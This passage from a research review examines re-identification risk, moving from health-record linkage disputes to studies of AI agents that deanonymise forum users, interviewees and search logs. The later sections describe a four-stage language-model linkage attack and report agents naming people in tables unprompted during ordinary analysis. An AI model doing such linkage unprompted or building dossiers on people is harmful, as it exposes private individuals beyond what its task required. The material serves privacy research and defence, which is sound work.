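People on this side of the debate also worry that too much caution could do harm. The Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data* (2011) summarises a paper by Barth-Jones and the law professor Jane Yakowitz on a Supreme Court case about prescription records. They warned that if HHS stopped distinguishing anonymised data from identifiable data, the result would be "nothing short of disastrous" for medical research, with little gain in privacy.

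De-identification can harm research even when researchers can still get the data. Barth-Jones warns that coarsening records to achieve k-anonymity can hide differences between groups of patients and distort statistical results without anyone noticing. In *Ethical Concerns, Conduct and Public Policy for Re-Identification and De-identification Practice*, Barth-Jones adds that hiding a patient's rare disease or ethnic group can exclude that patient from research that might help people like them.

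These losses to medical research are a reason to measure the risk of re-identification carefully, but they don't mean the risk is small. A developer who scrubs forum posts before training a model would have to make a separate case for the value of the removed details.

### Genome volunteers

Sweeney and her students responded with a new test and cited Barth-Jones's 2012 paper as a reason for it. In *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013) studied volunteers who publish their DNA and medical histories online. Of 1,130 public profiles, 579 gave a full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The researchers looked for names in two outside sources and in the files participants had uploaded, and project staff checked the results.

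| Source of names | Profiles named | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of voter registrations | 130 | 93% |
| Public-records website | 156 | 87% |
| Names left in uploaded files | 103 | 82% |

Together the sources gave names for 241 profiles, or 42 percent. Of those names, 84 percent were correct, or 97 percent if nicknames such as Jim for James count as matches.

Barth-Jones objected that about 80 of the 241 names came only from the uploaded files, so those profiles were never de-identified. After excluding those profiles and the wrong matches, he calculated that linkage had named between 135 and 156 people, or 23 to 27 percent of the 579. He gave a range partly because the study's counts don't quite add up. That is less than a third of the famous 87 percent and slightly below his estimate of 29 percent for Cambridge.

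Sweeney and colleagues largely agreed about the causes. They pointed out that their voter data covered only about 72 percent of registrations, some data were poor, and people had moved. They also called the 87 percent figure an upper bound. Both sides therefore accept that incomplete registers greatly reduce the number of people an attacker can find.

The study gives less support to Barth-Jones's argument about wrong matches. Although many people were missing from the voter list, 93 percent of the names found through it were correct. Barth-Jones suspects that names in the files helped the researchers avoid errors, but only 12 of the names found through the voter list also appeared in the files. Only 10 percent of matches were correct in the HHS test, probably more because it used less specific details. Few people share a full birth date and five-digit ZIP code, so if the right person is missing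 from the voter list, the attacker usually finds nobody. With only an age and three-digit ZIP code, which many more people share, the attacker is more likely to find the wrong person.

The test also provides little evidence about data that someone has tried to protect. The Personal Genome Project (2013) responded that it promises participants neither anonymity nor confidentiality.

### Patients in the news

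Other studies used newspapers instead of registers. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney searched Washington State's hospital records, which cost $50, for people whose hospital stays had appeared in news stories. She matched 35 of 81, or 43 percent.

Barth-Jones calculated a much lower rate from the same project. He added five people whom an investigator had found by hand and divided the total of 40 by all 648,384 hospital stays in the file. The result is about one in 16,200, which he compared with a lifetime risk of one in 6,250 of being struck by lightning. But the team had looked for fewer than a hundred people, so his figure doesn't measure how hard the others would have been to find. Sweeney's 43 percent doesn't apply to patients in general either, because it covers only patients whose accidents had made the news.

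Many other states thought Washington was unusually exposed because it published patients' ages in months. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018), in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, tested this in Maine and Vermont, where published ages were less precise. They took names from local news stories about crashes, fires and other accidents. A program compared each person's age, sex, home area, hospital and quarter of admission with the state's records. The researchers then read the remaining candidates' diagnosis codes to see which fitted the reported injuries. They repeated the test after reducing the data to what Safe Harbor allows.

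| | Maine | Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Patients named in the news | 244 | 47 |
| Matched to one record, data as released | 69 (28%) | 16 (34%) |
| Matched to one record, Safe Harbor version | 8 (3%) | 5 (11%) |

In the Safe Harbor version of the Vermont data, every patient who matched any record matched at least seven before the researchers looked at the diagnoses. The researchers then used the injuries to narrow the matches to one record for each of five patients. Coarser ages and locations could not prevent this, because the description of the accident was also part of the quasi-identifier. A match could also reveal much more than the accident, as with a student hit by a car whose record listed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

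Nobody confirmed the matches in either state. Yoo and colleagues assumed they were as accurate as those in Washington, where a reporter had contacted patients (eight, by Barth-Jones's count). That assumption is weak for Maine, whose file covered only patients admitted to hospital. Some people in the news stories may have gone home the same day, and any match for them would have been to another patient's record. The paper's breakdown of the Maine matches also adds up to 61, not 69.

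### Which objections survive

The new studies support Barth-Jones's claim that the percentage of people who are unique greatly overstates how many an attacker can name. They also partly support his defence of the federal standard. Safe Harbor cut the matches in Maine from 69 to eight, but the test on 15,000 patients had tried only demographic linkage.

His explanation of the Weld case supports the other side more than he acknowledges. If news coverage made the governor identifiable, anyone whose accident appears in a local paper is similarly identifiable. Yoo and colleagues point out that employers, friends and relatives may know as much as a reporter.

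Barth-Jones also argued in 2012 that few people would bother to try re-identification. He said a nosy neighbour could learn more by searching someone's rubbish for prescription bottles, and large-scale attacks would take too much skill and labour. This argument has weakened more than his others if Lermen and colleagues are right that language models now do most of that work.

### What this view predicts for text

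Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, take a similar view of hospital notes. They judge the risk very low if the notes are de-identified and stay in a secure system open only to vetted researchers. They multiply the probabilities that scrubbing misses an identifier, that a reader recognises it as real, and that an attacker gains access. The best scrubbing tools miss 1 to 3 percent of identifiers, and they put the other two probabilities close to zero.

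This calculation omits a risk that Ford and colleagues describe elsewhere in the same paper. Even if scrubbing removes every identifier, a patient may be identifiable from unusual circumstances, such as living on the fourteenth floor of a council block with a broken lift. They say an attacker could use such details to find only one person at a time, but an agent can run thousands of such searches. Their estimate also depends heavily on restricted access, which a publicly downloadable corpus lacks.

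For a web corpus, the register consists of whatever an attacker can find online under real names. Suppose a scrubbed post describes a nurse in a small town who has twins and a rare blood disorder. An agent finds a newspaper profile of a nurse there with twins and names her as the writer. But the writer may be another nurse whom no newspaper has mentioned. If Barth-Jones is right, such mistakes should be common, especially when a post gives only broad details like occupation and region.

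A fair test would include writers for whom no named source exists and count how often the agent names someone anyway. In *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy*, Barth-Jones (2016) calls for similar checks in research on tabular data, namely random samples, verified matches and published error rates.

If this view is right, an attack should also identify far fewer people in a random sample than in a group chosen because its members have public profiles. Most of the people it identifies should be those others have already written about, or those whose age, ethnicity or illness is rare where they live. An attack could therefore identify very few of the people in a corpus but a large share of those whose accident, illness or court case had been reported in a newspaper.

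## The case that free text is a different problem

Sweeney and Barth-Jones disagree about how many people an attacker can name, but both work with tables. Other researchers doubt that methods built for tables work on text. A paragraph has no columns, it may describe several people, and most of its details aren't in any register. Some of these differences make re-identification easier and others make it harder.

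### Why text can be easier to link

A hospital can check its table column by column for details that outsiders might also have, but nobody can do this for prose. According to *PIMENTO* (2026), a proposal for running queries on private text, sensitive information there "has no fixed representation", since a writer may spread it over several sentences, hint at it, or reveal it through a combination of facts that are harmless on their own. This makes linkage easier, because an attacker can succeed with any one combination that the person scrubbing the text missed.

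The European Commission and its critics are now arguing over this point. In July 2026 the Commission set out how Alphabet must anonymise Google searches before sharing them with competing search engines. One filter looks for individual names and words in a query that fewer than 50 signed-in users have searched for. It doesn't check whether the whole query is rare. The Commission reasoned that query text "should not be considered a quasi-identifier", because an attacker is unlikely to know exactly what someone typed.

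Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer examined six months of filtered searches from Ireland in *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) and found that about 18 percent of the queries were unique, because common words can combine into a rare query. The data came from Alphabet, whose own stricter proposal the Commission had rejected. A unique query doesn't necessarily identify the person who typed it, and many of the people the researchers did identify had typed a name, email address or home address that the filter missed.

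Prose can also identify its author by style. Spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases vary between writers, whereas a ZIP code looks the same whoever typed it. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital record in which the style of one sentence reveals which doctor wrote it. Such clues also make linkage easier, and deleting facts from a text leaves much of its style in place.

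An attacker who starts from text can look for a match anywhere on the web, in whatever form the details appear, and doesn't need a list with matching columns. *Anonymisation Models for Text Data* (Lison, Pilán and colleagues, 2021) discusses a biography of a man who was a visiting professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1964 and 1965 on a Fulbright fellowship. Anyone who found a list of the Fulbright recipients there could probably name him. Having more sources makes linkage easier, although nobody can say how complete the web is as a register.

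### When the original is still online

For a public web page, an attacker may not need to infer anything. Suppose a developer scrubs a signed blog post and puts it in a corpus. Most of its sentences stay the same, so a reader can paste one into a search engine and find the original with the author's name on it. Lawyers and computer scientists call this phrase search. Lison and Anderson indexed 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and found that 93 percent of distinct eight-word phrases and 60 percent of distinct single words occurred in only one judgment.

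Paraphrasing gives limited protection against re-identification. When a small language model rewrote court texts without a list of the rare phrases, about 60 percent of the phrases that identified a single judgment survived. With such a list, the model removed nearly all of them. But a program that compared documents by meaning instead of wording still found the right original in most cases until about half the words were gone.

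This assumes that the attacker can search the original texts. Lison and Anderson write that the risk of linkage disappears if the attacker doesn't have them. That is true of phrase search, but an attacker can still match an event described in a scrubbed text to a newspaper story that uses different words.

The risk of re-identification depends heavily on whether the source text was public or private. A public page is easy to trace, but an attacker who traces it learns mostly what anyone could already read. Hospital notes and chat logs have no public original, so an attacker must work from the details, as Sweeney did, and a successful match reveals something new. Deleted pages fall in between, because the corpus may keep a copy after the writer has taken the page down. Someone who finds the signed version in a web archive can then connect the text to the writer's name, which the writer had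 tried to prevent.

Public text can also be private in a looser sense. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, distinguish text available to the public from text its writer meant for the public. People post other people's addresses to harass them, and many social media posts are meant for friends. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, report that Common Crawl's December 2024 archive contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, most of them presumably published by accident.

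### Why text can be harder to link

A birth date is a good key because it is exact and the same in every file. Free text contains few keys like that. People write "a few years ago" or "a small town", and some deliberately alter details such as their job or number of children when they post about a family quarrel. The Netflix attack worked even when a few ratings were wrong, but a short text may not contain enough true details to make up for the false ones.

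Many texts contain no personal details. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) searched the opening messages of 40,000 chatbot conversations for personal disclosures and ended up with 166, or 0.4 percent. The real share is probably higher, because they left out sexual content and languages other than English, and because people may reveal more later in a conversation. Still, an attacker who picked messages at random would find no personal disclosures in most of them.

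Details in free text may describe someone other than the writer. Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob asks her who will get custody of the children, and Bob then tells Charlie. Alice can be at risk from these later messages, which she didn't write and can't delete. An attacker who reads Bob's messages and assumes they are about Bob will look for the wrong person. This mistake can't happen with a hospital table, because each row belongs to one patient.

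One person's writing is also usually scattered. AOL's user number linked Thelma Arnold's searches, but a corpus may contain fifty posts by the same woman with nothing to link them, and each may be too vague to trace. This makes linkage harder, though sometimes the text itself connects the posts. In the Irish search data, which had no user numbers, Sánchez and colleagues found dozens of home postcodes that recurred as the starting point in requests for directions. They also found that all of a week's queries in certain minority languages fell on a single day, which suggested one traveller or a small group. Both methods depend on a rare feature that recurs, and most posts about work or children have no such feature.

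The last difference is that nobody has counted how many people fit a description in prose. Sweeney and Golle used census tables, but no equivalent exists for life stories, so it is harder for an attacker to know whether only one person matches.

### A nurse's paragraph

Consider this invented post:

> I'm a night nurse at a small hospital in Vermont and the mother of twins. I keep bees. Last winter I sang at a patient's funeral because she had no family left.

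Bits measure how far each detail narrows the search. A detail that fits half the population is worth one bit, one that fits a quarter is worth two, and one that fits a share *p* of people is worth −log₂ *p* bits. The United States has about 340 million people, so about 28 bits (log₂ 340,000,000 ≈ 28.3) are enough to single out one person.

The method works reasonably well for Sweeney's three details. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts a ZIP code at 13.8 bits, a birth date at 14.9 and sex at 1, totaling 29.7. If 340 million people fell at random into 2^29.7 equally likely combinations, about 68 percent would have a combination no one else had. Golle found 63 percent using census data.

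The table below applies the same arithmetic to the nurse. The shares are rough guesses, chosen to show the method. The left half treats the details as independent, while the right half gives the share of people matching all the earlier details who also match the next one.

| Detail | Share of all Americans | Bits | People left | Share of those still left | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
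| Lives in Vermont | 1 in 520 | 9.0 | 650,000 | 1 in 520 | 9.0 | 650,000 |
| Nurse | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 6,500 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 6,500 |
| Works nights | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 130 | 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 1,600 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 65 | 7 in 8 | 0.2 | 1,400 |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 1 in 30 | 4.9 | 48 |

The five details leave about 48 women, as shown on the right. The 28-bit total on the left seems to leave only the writer because it counts each detail as if it were unrelated to the others. Few Americans work nights, but many nurses do, so "night" adds much less once we know that the writer is a nurse. Most nurses are women, so her sex adds almost nothing.

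The beekeeping is harder to assess. If one in 2,000 of these women keeps bees, the writer is almost certainly the only one, but if one in 50 does, there is probably another. Nobody has counted beekeepers among mothers who work nights in Vermont hospitals, though a decent national estimate may exist. No source gives the share of people who have sung at a patient's funeral. That detail may do more to identify the writer than all the others together, and a colleague who was there could recognize her from it alone.

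The calculation also depends on the post being true. If the nurse wrote "Vermont" to hide that she lives in New Hampshire, all 48 candidates are wrong.

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, automated this kind of estimate with a method called BRANCH. A language model orders the details, identifies which depend on which, and estimates the share of people who fit each. Multiplying the shares by the population gives *k*, the expected number of people who match. In one of their examples, a woman says that she is autistic and has social anxiety. A model that missed the connection used 10 percent for social anxiety, although the figure among autistic people is about 50 percent, so it counted 3.3 bits instead of about one.

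With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the human answer for 73 percent of the test documents. The human answers were themselves estimates. When the annotators used the same method on 100 groups of known size, they were off by 22 percent on average, which is good, but a census or a university had counted those groups. Li and colleagues, who adapted BRANCH, explain that it starts by selecting details that population statistics can plausibly cover, and they acknowledge that their own version isn't calibrated against real statistics. Newer models may reproduce census figures more accurately, but that won't help with details that population statistics don't cover, such as the funeral.

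Even with a correct *k*, we can tell little about who could name the writer. Zheng and colleagues point out that *k* = 1 means someone who knows the person and the circumstances could recognise her, not that anyone on the internet could.

### k-anonymity without columns

K-anonymity, the standard remedy for tables, runs into the same problem. Lison and colleagues explain that it assumes each record describes one person and that someone has already sorted the columns into identifiers, quasi-identifiers and confidential details. Free text meets neither condition. They review four attempts to define a similar standard for documents.

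*K-safety* starts with a list of people to protect and the terms an attacker might associate with each of them. A document is safe if all its terms also fit at least K−1 other people on the list. With K = 5, the nurse could mention Vermont, twins and bees only if at least four other listed people were known for all three. An attacker would then have at most a one in five chance of picking her, but the method requires listing in advance everything an attacker might know about each person. *K-confusability* replaces the list with a trained classifier and edits the document until the classifier can't single out one person. A better model might still identify the right person.

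*T-plausibility* replaces sensitive words with vaguer ones, such as "bees" with "a hobby", until at least *t* different originals could have produced the result. This measure counts possible documents rather than possible people, and the count depends heavily on the length of the text and how finely the dictionary divides its categories.

*C-sanitise* gives up on counting people. It measures how strongly each term points to a protected person by how often the two appear together on the web, compared with how often they would by chance:

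PMI(*t*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*t*, *c*) / (*p*(*t*) × *p*(*c*)) ]

The program removes terms that identify the person, alone or in combination. It left "University of Wisconsin–Madison" in the Fulbright scholar's biography because few pages mention him and the university together. An attacker needs only one such page, so a measure based on how often pages mention a person and a term together misses the sort of link that Sweeney used.

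People don't agree on the quasi-identifiers either. Lison and colleagues asked five researchers to mark everything in eight short Wikipedia biographies that could help identify the subject. They generally agreed on direct identifiers but disagreed about professions and roles such as "founder". Two of them masked about half of the text, and the other three masked less than 30 percent. Their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test was small and the annotators were untrained. The subjects were also well-known scientists, about whom almost any fact can be found by searching, so annotators might disagree less about ordinary people's posts.

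One can also treat the whole text as a single value and keep it only if several people wrote the same thing. Alphabet proposed this for its search data, with a threshold of 30 people for the query and five for the query combined with details such as location. The rule can work for searches because thousands of people type the same few words, but the Commission still rejected the proposal as too damaging to the data. The rule would delete almost all forum posts and hospital notes, because they hardly ever repeat word for word.

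Other researchers impose columns on free text. *PIMENTO* converts text into a database and then applies privacy rules to the database. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, gives each test record one direct identifier and five indirect ones from a set list, which makes the risk of re-identification easy to score. Both approaches can count identifying details because someone has chosen beforehand which ones to include. A database of the nurse's post, for example, would probably have a field for her job but none for the funeral.

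### Privacy without a missing name

Brown and colleagues think the problem extends beyond names. Scrubbing assumes that someone can specify, recognise and remove private information. In their divorce example, deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's question about custody, and deleting the whole conversation leaves what Bob told Charlie. The secret can be worded in many ways, it is unclear which text reveals it, and Alice isn't the only one who has written about it. Information can also stay private when many people know it. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for about a year before they published, and a rule that treats information as harmless once *k* people share it would not have protected their work.

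They make a similar objection to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one record can affect a trained model. A training procedure *A* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, the model reveals little about whether a given record was in the data. But the developer has to decide what a record is. If a record is one sentence, the model can still learn about the divorce from all the other sentences that mention it. If a record is everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages aren't covered. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly meant for public use. That would exclude much of the web, and they don't offer a practical way to tell which pages qualify.

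Mireshghallah and Li also argue that researchers have focused on the wrong privacy risks. They sort privacy incidents into five kinds: models repeating training data, providers exposing users' chats, agents leaking what they have access to, models inferring traits such as location from ordinary text, and models gathering scattered facts about a named person. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, 92 percent concerned the first two kinds, and only 0.2 percent, about three papers, concerned the last. A language model classified the papers and agreed with a human on 96 percent of a sample of 50. The figures show what researchers studied, not how often people are harmed, so they can't establish that the neglected kinds are worse.

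Gathering facts works in the opposite direction from linkage, because it starts with a name and looks for details. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT's research tool about a particular person, and the tool found the name of that person's cat in a comment on a web page. Pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions. The user already knew who the person was, so there was no de-identified record to match. Sweeney's precedent has little bearing on this case, and neither k-anonymity nor a perfectly scrubbed corpus would have prevented it.

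### The reply that it is a matter of degree

People who think the precedent applies can accept nearly all of these differences and still say the basic mechanism is the same. Lison and Anderson, who work on text, hold that the central idea of linkage "carries over to text", with rare phrases serving as quasi-identifiers. Brown and colleagues themselves compare scrubbing with failed attempts to anonymise large tables by removing some columns. Earlier re-identification cases also had some of the features said to set text apart, since the Netflix data lacked a list of quasi-identifiers and the AOL data was free text.

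Correlated details aren't new either. Sweeney warned in 2000 that nobody can generally predict how rare a combination is from how common its parts are. Her example was a Chicago ZIP code that was mainly a retirement community, with fewer than twelve residents under 65. Men of 36 and Chicago addresses are both common in Illinois, but being 36 and living in that ZIP code nearly identified a man. The nurse who works nights is the opposite case, because that combination is more common than its parts suggest.

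The reply is convincing on whether an attacker can link text, but much weaker on whether anyone can certify that text is safe. Sweeney could look up the retirement community in the census, and a hospital that learned of the problem could coarsen the ZIP code and count again. There is no equivalent count for the funeral, so nobody can calculate whether the text has been coarsened enough. An attacker can still find a match without knowing *k*.

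## Can AI agents link unsigned text to named people?

The attack by Lermen and colleagues has four stages, two of which had no real equivalent in the Netflix attack of 2008.

| Stage | Netflix attack | Language-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Unnecessary, because ratings and dates already came in columns | A model reads a person's posts and summarises the telling details |
| Search | A program scores every record by its similarity to the known ratings | A program retrieves the 15 or 100 profiles closest in meaning |
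| Reason | Absent, because the top-scoring record is the only candidate | A model picks the likeliest candidate from the shortlist, or none |
| Calibrate | The program reports a match only if the top score leads by a set margin | The attack gives a name only if its confidence is high enough |

The search stage uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This lets a program compare one profile with tens of thousands of others. The closest profile is often the wrong one, but in a test on Reddit users, the right person was among the 15 closest about 80 percent of the time. A model can then read the closest profiles and rule out, for example, a candidate who finished university ten years too late.

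An attacker can calibrate the matches by asking the model how confident it is. Lermen and colleagues also tried a tournament, in which a model compared proposed matches two at a time and judged which was more plausible. The tournament needs many proposed matches, so it suits someone attacking thousands of accounts better than someone looking for one person.

### Hacker News users with known names

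Before testing the stages separately, Lermen and colleagues gave the whole job to an agent with web access. They needed people whose names they could check, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public bios linked to their LinkedIn pages. The test had three steps:

1. A model summarised each user's comments as a profile, with facts such as career history and interests.
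2. A model removed names, usernames, links and other details that would lead straight to the person.
3. The agent tried to name the person from the edited description alone.

The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67 percent recall). It gave 25 wrong names (90 percent precision) and abstained on nearly all the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. Lermen and colleagues say that such an agent takes minutes per person, while a human investigator would take hours.

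They also warn that these profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". A user who links to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to stay anonymous, and probably mentions employers and cities more freely than one who is. The edited profiles also kept the names of institutions and of people the user knew, though a scrubbing program would remove many of them. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, recall ranged from 25 to 52 percent and precision from 72 to 90 percent.

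### From 0.1 to 45 percent

The agent's results don't show how much of its success came from the model rather than the search engine. To separate the two, Lermen and colleagues ran the four stages on a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They removed names and links from the accounts, then tried to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same person's account. An attacker who wanted to find out what a particular person writes under a pseudonym would also start from a named profile.

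| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the stricter setting, the full attack found the accounts of about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. Reasoning helped most there, raising recall tenfold over search alone. The models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

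The 0.1 percent is a weak benchmark because the older method had to reduce each person's posts to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities, companies and programming languages. The figure reflects how poorly a method designed for tabular data works on prose, and a skilled investigator might still have found these users.

The models might also have seen some of the posts in training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training corpora include Hacker News but not LinkedIn. They point out that recall rose with more reasoning effort, which memorization alone wouldn't explain.

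The task gets harder only gradually as the pool grows. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68 percent with 1,000 accounts to 55 percent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45 percent for a million accounts and 27 percent for 100 million, though the latter pool is far larger than any they tested. Recall at 99 percent precision is also less certain than it appears in the table, since it was 33 percent with the full pool in the experiment on pool size.

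### How much writing the attacker has

A fairer comparison with the Netflix attack uses film discussions on Reddit. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who had posted in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each person's two sets of posts as separate accounts. A model turned the posts into lists of films, estimated ratings and dates, so both methods worked from the same kind of information.

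The language-model attack matched 8.5 percent of users at 90 percent precision and 2.8 percent at 99 percent precision, where the older method matched nobody. Recall was low because most users had mentioned very few films in both places. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3 percent for users with one film in common and 48 percent for those with ten or more.

Those results are much lower than the 2008 Netflix percentages, which came from tests that copied ratings out of the same record the program was trying to find. The Reddit test matched separate remarks by the same person, perhaps months apart, with no one-to-five scores for the films. That is closer to what an attacker would face with two pieces of ordinary writing.

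Attacks work far better on long histories. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, with a year's gap between them so that the two sets wouldn't cover the same news. They matched about a third of the users at 99 percent precision. Each set often contained hundreds of comments, which a model could combine into a description of the user's life, so the film results are a better guide to single posts with no account name attached.

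### Scientists who talked about their work

In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. These transcripts are a more realistic target than the Hacker News profiles because the interviewees hadn't published links to their names, but researchers have no list of true names to check their identifications against.

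In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists from their interviews. Many transcripts described one piece of research in detail, because the interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. A model picked out 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. An agent then searched for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Every attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

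Seven transcripts produced a match with the highest rating. Li compared these transcripts with the matching publications and accepted six of the matches. The seventh interviewee's project seemed to be unpublished, though the agent had found similar papers by an overlapping group of people. A matching publication doesn't always identify the interviewee. Some of the six were theses, which have only one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the transcript reveals who did what.

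Three other groups attacked the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the scientists' interviews, and *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did much the same. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews.

| Study | Transcripts attacked | Matches | Check on the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | Comparison with the publication by hand |
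| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | Comparison with the person's academic profile by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 6 | Several details had to agree with public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | 43 | The same name had to recur in repeated runs |

The success rates range from 27 percent for Lermen and colleagues to 3.4 percent for Wen and Li, largely because the studies started from different groups. As a share of all 125 scientists, the nine matches are 7 percent and Li's six are 5 percent. The counts may overlap, so they can't be added together. Ko and colleagues couldn't tell whether their six were the same people as the earlier six, because neither study disclosed names.

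The agent that found the nine scientists named 11 people in total. Lermen and colleagues rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, for a precision of 82 percent. With only 11 names, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent, even if all nine accepted matches were correct.

Wen and Li's 43 "verified" matches are those for which the attack gave consistent answers. On the first pass, their agent gave confident answers for 124 transcripts. Sixty of these pointed to the published dataset, three to businesses or other organisations, and 61 to individuals. Wen and Li then ran the attack up to four times on each promising transcript, and kept a match if the same person came up at least three times, including at least twice with high confidence.

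Repetition filters out lucky guesses but not errors that the agent makes every time, such as choosing someone with a well-known website who does the same unusual job. Barth-Jones's objection about incomplete registers therefore still applies, and Wen and Li acknowledge that their matches remain uncertain. They then built AgentDoxx, a test suite of artificial interviews based on people whose names they knew.

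The matches also came disproportionately from scientists, while only three came from the 125 interviews with creative professionals. Universities and journals list scientists' work under their names, which gives an agent an unusually complete record to search. A nurse or an electrician might describe a working day in as much detail but have no publications to match it to.

Li reported the results to Anthropic a day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to having their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews included a statement that participants' answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

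A match reveals information that the person hadn't published under their own name. Some scientists criticised their collaborators or admitted doubts about their technical skills, and others described uses of AI that might break the rules of a journal or employer.

### Search histories and chat logs

Ko and colleagues also tested agents on the Netflix and AOL data. In the Netflix test, agents had to pick out a subscriber from a pool of 1,000 using a few ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79 percent of the time, the original method 56 percent, and Claude 4.5 53 percent. The original method reached 60 percent when its settings allowed for the full range of date errors, which narrows GPT-5's lead slightly. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the original method both reached about 99 percent.

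GPT-5 therefore helped most where information was scarce. It also needed only general instructions to compare films, scores and dates, whereas researchers had to design a scoring formula for the 2008 attack.

The AOL search histories are closer to training text. Thelma Arnold's searches had included her surname, but Ko and colleagues excluded histories in which users identified themselves, for instance by searching for their own name. From the rest, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access named ten people whose public records fitted the searches.

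The researchers chose histories with plenty of clues, so 10 out of 40 isn't a success rate for AOL users in general. The evidence is also weaker than in Arnold's case, since she confirmed that the searches were hers. But the test suggests that the *New York Times* reporters weren't just lucky to find a surname. Some people's searches about a specialised job, a local institution and a few places they often went were enough for an agent to reach a name.

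Ko and colleagues had better evidence for a set of ChatGPT logs from their own group of at most 12 users. A model selected 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916 sessions. The researchers replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders and gave all 30 conversations to an agent at once. The agent searched the web and correctly named one member of the group. An agent picking at random from everyone with a public profile would be very unlikely to name a member. However, the researchers had no record of which user had written which session.

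The agent combined a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of events in the conversations. Nobody had told it which conversations belonged together, though having all 30 at once made that easier to work out. Most conversations supported only a description broad enough to fit many people.

### Identification as a by-product

An agent may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented ten-record tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Only one person appeared in both tables. In one example, the user asked whether customers who review products also spend more, a reasonable question for an analyst. The researchers counted a link if the agent identified the shared person at any point in the conversation.

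| Model | Ordinary analysis | Request to find anyone in both tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% |

The large difference between the models in the first column has little to do with ability. GPT-5 could find the match in most cases when asked, but usually didn't provide it unprompted. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the rate of links during ordinary analysis to between 0 and 7 percent, while the share of tasks the models completed fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

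These tables are much easier to link than prose because they have matching columns, only ten people and a guaranteed match, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would name the author of a forum post. The results do weaken Barth-Jones's argument that re-identification is rare because few people would bother to try. A company could give an agent de-identified chat logs and a customer file to study complaints, and the agent could name someone who complained without being asked to.

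### Dossiers as a source of names

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a known person from sources that anyone can query online. The dossier contains far more than the few facts in a voter list. The agent answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers estimated that their dossiers would take a person a median of 30 hours to compile.

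The agent found some details that the volunteers thought they had kept private. It found two relationships that had overlapped, and it used a family's email domain to work out a home address that one volunteer believed wasn't recorded anywhere online.

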